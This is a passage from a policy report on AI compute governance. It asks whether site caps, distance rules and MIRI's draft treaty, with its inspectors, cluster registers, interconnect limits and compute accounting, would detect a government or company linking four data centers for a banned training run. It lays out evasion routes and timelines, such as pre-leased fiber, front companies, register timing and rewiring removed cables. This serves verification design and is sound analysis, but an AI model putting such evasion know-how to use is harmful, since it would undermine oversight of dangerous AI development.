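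Smaller countries would have even less room. Germany and South Korea are both less than 1,000 km long, so each could have only one large site. Their governments would probably either reject a rule that let the United States have a dozen or ask for exceptions that would weaken it. A 150 km rule would be much easier to accept, since the United States would have room for about 400 sites, but Singapore could still have only one.

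The parties could apply the rule only to sites with the same owner, so competitors could still build data centers next to each other. But a government that wanted to break the agreement could order two companies with neighboring sites to connect them, and a private owner could build a neighboring site through a front company.

A minimum distance would also affect ordinary cloud users. Cloud companies often put several data centers within tens of kilometers of each other so that one can take over from another without losing recent data. If the sites had to be 1,000 km apart, every update to a shared record would take at least 10 milliseconds to send and confirm. That delay hardly matters to a training run with 17-second steps, but it would slow a bank's database that made thousands of small updates in sequence.

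Many existing sites would also violate a minimum-distance rule. Google, for example, would probably have to close or move most of its four large sites in and around eastern Nebraska under either a 150 km or a 1,000 km minimum. Replacements would take one to two years to build. If the parties exempted existing sites instead, the rule would not cover the sites that are easiest to link.

Hollow-core fiber, which guides light through a gas-filled core instead of solid glass, could weaken the rule further. *On the Impact of Gas-Line Absorption in Long-Haul C+L-Band Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (2026) finds that it could reduce the number of amplifier sites on a 1,000 km link by a factor of 2.7. Owners would have to lay new cable to benefit, so it would affect future routes more than existing ones.

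### Keeping sites away from fiber

The distance to the nearest suitable cable often matters more than the distance between sites, so an agreement could instead require every capped site to be at least 100 km from any long-distance fiber route. An owner who wanted a high-capacity link would then have to dig at least 100 km at each end, whether the other site was 200 km or 2,000 km away. This would probably take a private company many months.

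Developers choose locations in the opposite way. Fiber Broadband Association's *The Underappreciated Need to Enable AI and Data Center Growth* (2025) reports that owners of early large data centers in Grant County, Washington, credited the available fiber as well as cheap electricity for their choice of location. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* says developers increasingly look for power and high-capacity fiber together. Most existing sites would therefore fail such a rule.

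Remote sites might not stay remote either. Fierce Network cites an estimate that American companies need to build 92,000 miles (148,000 km) of new fiber routes in five years to keep up with data centers. To keep capped sites remote, the parties would have to either require owners to move whenever a new cable came close or stop carriers from building near the sites, which would also deprive nearby towns of better connections.

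The larger difficulty is that a data center needs some connection to be useful, and once a cable reaches the site, the owner can add capacity without digging. To prevent this, the agreement would have to limit the cable to a few strands, prohibit spare ducts and restrict the equipment at each end. Even then, low-communication training might need only 16 gigabits per second, and a single pair of strands can carry many times that.

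A bandwidth limit like Scher and Thiergart's, which would cap how much data could enter and leave each site, would avoid these problems. It would work equally well for sites 1 km apart and 5,000 km apart, however close the nearest cable was. But it would require inspectors inside the data centers, which a distance rule would largely avoid. A distance rule is therefore most useful where governments refuse to admit inspectors, although nobody could then check whether the sites were already linked.

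## What other parties would see, and when, under a draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would put inspectors inside data centers, so it is a useful test of how early other parties could notice a link-up. Governments would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to a coalition led by the United States and China, whose inspectors would monitor the chips, but large sites would not be capped. The draft would also ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

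The four-site run of 10^27 operations would be illegal however the owner arranged the chips, because it is a thousand times the ban's limit of 10^24. A single site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass that limit in about seven hours.

With only a per-site cap, other parties could count an owner's chips without learning what the chips were doing. MIRI's draft agreement would add a violation that inspectors could look for throughout the run. A site cap alone would also let the owner legally begin the run at one site while crews link the others, but under MIRI's draft, starting early could expose the plan before the link was ready.

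The draft sets deadlines for most of the steps that matter here:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First register of clusters | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Updated register | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before moving chips | 14 days |
| Reply to another country's concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
| Access for a challenge inspection | 24 hours |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

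Linking finished sites doesn't move any chips, so the 14-day notice wouldn't apply. The register has to list the connections between chips as well as the chips, but an owner who completed a link just after one update might not have to report it for almost 90 days.

### When several sites count as one cluster

The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, work on the same task over a network, or sit in machines linked by connections totaling more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI chose this threshold because AI hardware normally uses much faster connections, while almost no home or building other than a data center has an internet connection that fast.

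A single 400-gigabit wavelength carries 16 times that limit. The slowest version of the four-site run, which uses low-communication training and averages 16 gigabits per second, would be under the limit, but the sites would still count as one cluster because they were working on the same task. The same-task condition is harder to enforce than a speed limit because inspectors who find one group of chips may not be able to prove that it is working with others.

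The definition matters most for small holdings. Each of the four capped sites is thousands of times the threshold of 16, so inspectors would already be there whether or not the owner linked the sites.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit to its definition of a covered cluster, which had counted only computing speed. A group of chips now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory determines how large a model a group of chips can hold, so groups slow enough to escape registration under the original definition could have had enough memory to train a large model together.

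*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training runs of this kind. The results suggest that the memory limit would force a violator to use about five times as many groups to train an equally good model, and would raise the cost by roughly half. MIRI's announcement a month earlier had said the cost would nearly double. The extra groups matter more than the extra cost, because a larger operation needs more staff and suppliers, any of whom might report it.

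### The first sign on each route

No article in the draft provides for tracking carrier contracts or orders for optical equipment, so other parties would learn of the earliest signs of a link-up only through intelligence agencies or people who chose to report them. The table uses the earlier estimates for 80 km links, except with a new cable 500 km long.

| How the owner links the sites | First sign after the decision | Provision most likely to pick it up | Time before joint training |
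|---|---|---|---|
| Any route, with no equipment in storage | Order to an equipment maker | Whistleblower protection (Article X) | Over 13 months, at late-2026 delivery times |
| Leased wavelengths | Order to a carrier | Whistleblower protection (Article X) | 1–90 days |
| Spare fiber, with equipment in storage | Inquiry to a fiber owner | Whistleblower protection (Article X) | 6–20 weeks |
| Fiber leased in advance, with equipment in storage | Workers installing equipment at the sites | Inspectors and cameras (Article VII) | 3–9 weeks |
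| New cable, private company | Permit applications | National intelligence (Article X) | About 1–2 years |
| New cable, government in a hurry | Digging | Satellites (Article X) | 8–16 weeks |
| Links that already work | A change in chip use | Inspectors and measurements (Article VII) | Hours to days |

The draft's whistleblower protections explicitly cover suppliers and contractors, so they would include a carrier's planners and an equipment maker's sales staff. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and member countries would offer them asylum. But they would have to realize that an ordinary-looking order was suspicious. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private violators but not against states. Where the state owns the carriers, as in China, employees would take a much greater risk by reporting an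 order.

Installation work at the sites is a more dependable sign, because the inspectors would already be in the building and could ask what each new cable was for and where it went. Unless the links already work, someone has to connect new equipment at both ends before training can start. With leased wavelengths, this might happen only a few days beforehand, but installing and testing the owner's own transponders takes weeks.

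The draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at facilities that a government considers sensitive, such as military sites. If the four sites were military, other parties might have to rely on measurements of chip use.

A new cable would be the easiest link to notice from outside. The draft bans interfering with other countries' satellites or deliberately concealing things from them, in language taken from the ABM Treaty. Satellites could easily photograph hundreds of crews digging between two declared AI sites, although the pictures wouldn't show whose data the cable would carry.

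If the links between data centers already work, the only sign is the training itself. In that case, a cap that applies only to individual sites gives no warning.

### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and ask the operator to list the jobs its chips run. They could then rerun a sample of those jobs elsewhere to check that the list was accurate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the overall check compute accounting. It means confirming that the declared jobs explain all the work the chips could have done, leaving no time for a large secret job.

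Inspectors wouldn't need very precise accounting to catch the four-site run. If they could account for only 95% of each site's chip time, the remaining 5% at one site could complete 10^24 operations in about six days, so they couldn't reliably enforce MIRI's limit. But the same 5% at all four sites would take almost four years to complete 10^27 operations. To finish in 72 days, the owner would have to use nearly every chip continuously, and any customers those chips had been serving would notice within hours.

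The technology for these checks isn't ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify how chips are used. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices that record network traffic or physical signs such as power use, and three on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

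Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify training from power use alone if a capable government was trying to mislead them. They think inspectors might be able to do it with temporary access to the owner's code, which would let them record what known jobs look like. Repeating the owner's jobs would require a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

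If governments don't trust any of these methods, inspectors can make sure the chips are off. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers this a last resort because it would also end legitimate use of the chips. MIRI's draft would require it whenever the coalition's technical staff couldn't get enough assurance about a site. The rule applies to "AI hardware," which the draft defines to include networking equipment, so the staff could presumably also order an owner to switch off a link between sites.

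### Limits between groups of chips

The draft also lets the technical staff limit communication inside a site. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, which would divide a capped site of 100,000 chips into about 780 groups. Each group could serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype of such a limit, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and installed software that recorded the traffic between them. They compared ordinary use of AI models with training.

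| Activity | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in text | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated ordinary use from training in all these tests. DiLoCo cut the training run's total traffic by about 99%, from over 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still far above the limit. Loading a model onto the chips was the only legitimate activity that exceeded the limit, and inspectors would need to allow an exception for it.

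The same limit would make training a two-trillion-parameter model impractically slow. Each exchange sends 4 terabytes in each direction, which would take 46 days at 1 megabyte per second. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, a group would still need about 15 hours to send its update, while the earlier four-site example allowed eight and a half minutes between exchanges. A group of 128 H100s also has only about 10,000 gigabytes of memory, which is probably too little to train a model of that size.

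Sarbakysh and Moskvin list several weaknesses in their prototype. They used only four chips and small models, and real data centers may have legitimate jobs that need more communication. The recording software ran on the monitored machines, so an owner could easily falsify its reports. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication than pretraining. Better low-communication training methods might also eventually stay under the limit. The prototype is good evidence that ordinary training and ordinary use look very different, but it doesn't show that a limit would withstand a government determined to defeat it.

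The important question about a link-up is how long the owner would need to remove the limits. Limits that exist only in software could be removed in minutes. If inspectors have taken out the fast cables between groups, the owner has to rewire every site. A typical large network has two layers of switches above the groups, with up to 100,000 cables in each layer for a site of this size. At five minutes per cable, 100 technicians working eight-hour days would take about three weeks to put them all back. If the switches were gone too, the owner would have to replace them.

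Rewiring would delay even an owner whose sites were already linked, because the owner would have to rewire a site before starting the run there. With three weeks of rewiring and a week of tests, the run would finish around day 100 instead of day 73. Inspectors would have those three weeks to notice 400 technicians replacing cables that the agreement had removed, work that, unlike an order for fiber, would have no innocent explanation.

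### From a sign to a response

Other parties can act on a warning only after they have understood it and agreed on what to do. Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspects another must first notify it, and the suspected country has five days to explain. If the explanation isn't convincing, the first country can go to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council can approve a challenge inspection of any suspected place, such as a carrier's building where two cables meet, and the host country must then give access within 24 hours.

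If the council took three days to decide and the inspectors needed five days on site, the whole process would take two weeks. That is faster than the Iran deal, which allowed up to 24 days just to settle a dispute over access. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would also have to approve the inspectors, and either could spend days arguing over whom to accept.

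Once the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows any member to sabotage or destroy the hardware as a last resort if there is credible evidence of a serious violation. The member doesn't need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterward. A veto therefore can't prevent every response, but the only response certain to stop the run quickly might be an attack on another major power.

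Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored data center can cut power to all its chips from a single point. That would stop the run within minutes if the host government cooperated. Their review doesn't cover how other countries should respond to a violation they detect, or what would make that response a deterrent.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement might leave too little time. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they are optimistic that good monitoring and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

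The 12-month notice of withdrawal wouldn't help much against a government that ignored it. Four linked sites could finish five runs of 10^27 operations in those 12 months.

### A timeline for the four sites

The next table compares two owners who each have four sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and all the transponders they need. One has already leased and tested the fiber and takes three weeks to link the sites. The other has no fiber and takes 20 weeks. Both wait until the sites are linked to start training, to avoid alerting the inspectors early. The table assumes inspectors need a week to report unexplained chip use and other parties need two more weeks to investigate. It also assumes there are no limits between groups of chips.

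| Event | Quick link-up | Slow link-up |
|---|---|---|
| Owner decides to join the sites | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Fiber owner receives an inquiry | Before the decision | Day 1 |
| Fiber owner signs a contract | Before the decision | Day 70 |
| Workers begin installing equipment | Day 1 | Day 70 |
| Joint training starts | Day 21 | Day 140 |
| Inspectors report unexplained chip use | Day 28 | Day 147 |
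| Other parties finish investigating | Day 42 | Day 161 |
| Owner has the finished model | Day 93 | Day 212 |

In both cases, the inspectors' report comes 65 days before the model is finished, and other parties have 51 days left after their investigation. The speed of the link-up doesn't affect these figures, because the inspectors are watching the chips. In the quick case, the training period gives much more warning than the link-up, which lasts only three weeks. In the slow case, the link-up could give more warning, but only if someone recognized the purpose of the inquiry or the contract.

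If other parties recognized the purpose of the installation work on its first day, they could finish investigating before training began, on day 15 in the quick case and day 84 in the slow one. If they waited for evidence from the chips, the owner would have a partly trained model by the time they finished investigating. After three weeks of joint training, the four sites would have completed about 2.9 × 10^26 operations, or 29% of the run. Stopping the run wouldn't remove that model, and Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that a country has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

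Without monitoring of chip use, other parties would get no warning during training. In the quick case, they might learn of the run only when the finished model appeared. A register update wouldn't help much either. If the owner had filed one on the day of the decision, the next would be due on day 90, three days before the run ended.

Smaller runs also leave little or no margin. Four linked sites can complete 3 × 10^26 operations in 22 days, which would leave one day after the investigation. They would finish a run of 10^26 operations in seven days, about when the inspectors would report. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 72 days to train now would take 24 days a year later, leaving other parties only three days to act. MIRI's draft restricts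 research on algorithms partly for this reason.

### Whether ambiguous signs give any warning

One objection is that these timelines count signs nobody would act on, because they look like ordinary business. One company, Cogent, says it could install up to 500 wavelengths a month, or 6,000 a year, whereas MIRI's draft allows only 20 challenge inspections per country per year. Governments that reacted to every large order would soon use up their inspections and lose credibility, but if they waited until the purpose was clear, the link would already be finished. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a discouraging precedent, since the United States could photograph the building from space and still took more than six years to get the Soviet Union to admit the violation.

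Automated monitoring of internet traffic probably wouldn't solve the problem. Rahman rates its effectiveness as very low, and Barnett expects that competent violators might defeat it. But both were writing about many small groups of chips. Traffic of several terabits per second between two declared AI sites would be much harder to overlook.

The objection is largely right about orders and contracts, at least under the current draft, but it is weaker for the sites themselves. Inspectors would only have to examine the wavelengths that end at a declared site, not all 6,000, and they would be there when technicians connected them. The agreement could also make a new link a less ambiguous sign by requiring notice before anyone adds one to a declared site, similar to the 14 days' notice members already have to give before they move chips. An unannounced link would then be a violation whatever its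 purpose, just as the Krasnoyarsk radar's location was.

Notice of a link wouldn't show whether the owner planned to misuse it, and companies would announce many legitimate links. But under the draft, chips have to be off if the technical staff conclude that they can't rule out prohibited training, even without proof of intent. Either council member could veto that decision.

A false alarm would be expensive. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, switching off four sites with a total of 400,000 H100-equivalents would cost $19 million to $29 million a day, or roughly $270 million to $400 million for a two-week investigation. Governments would hesitate to impose that cost on the basis of a fiber contract, but they would have a much stronger case if every chip at the four sites had been running an undeclared job for a week.
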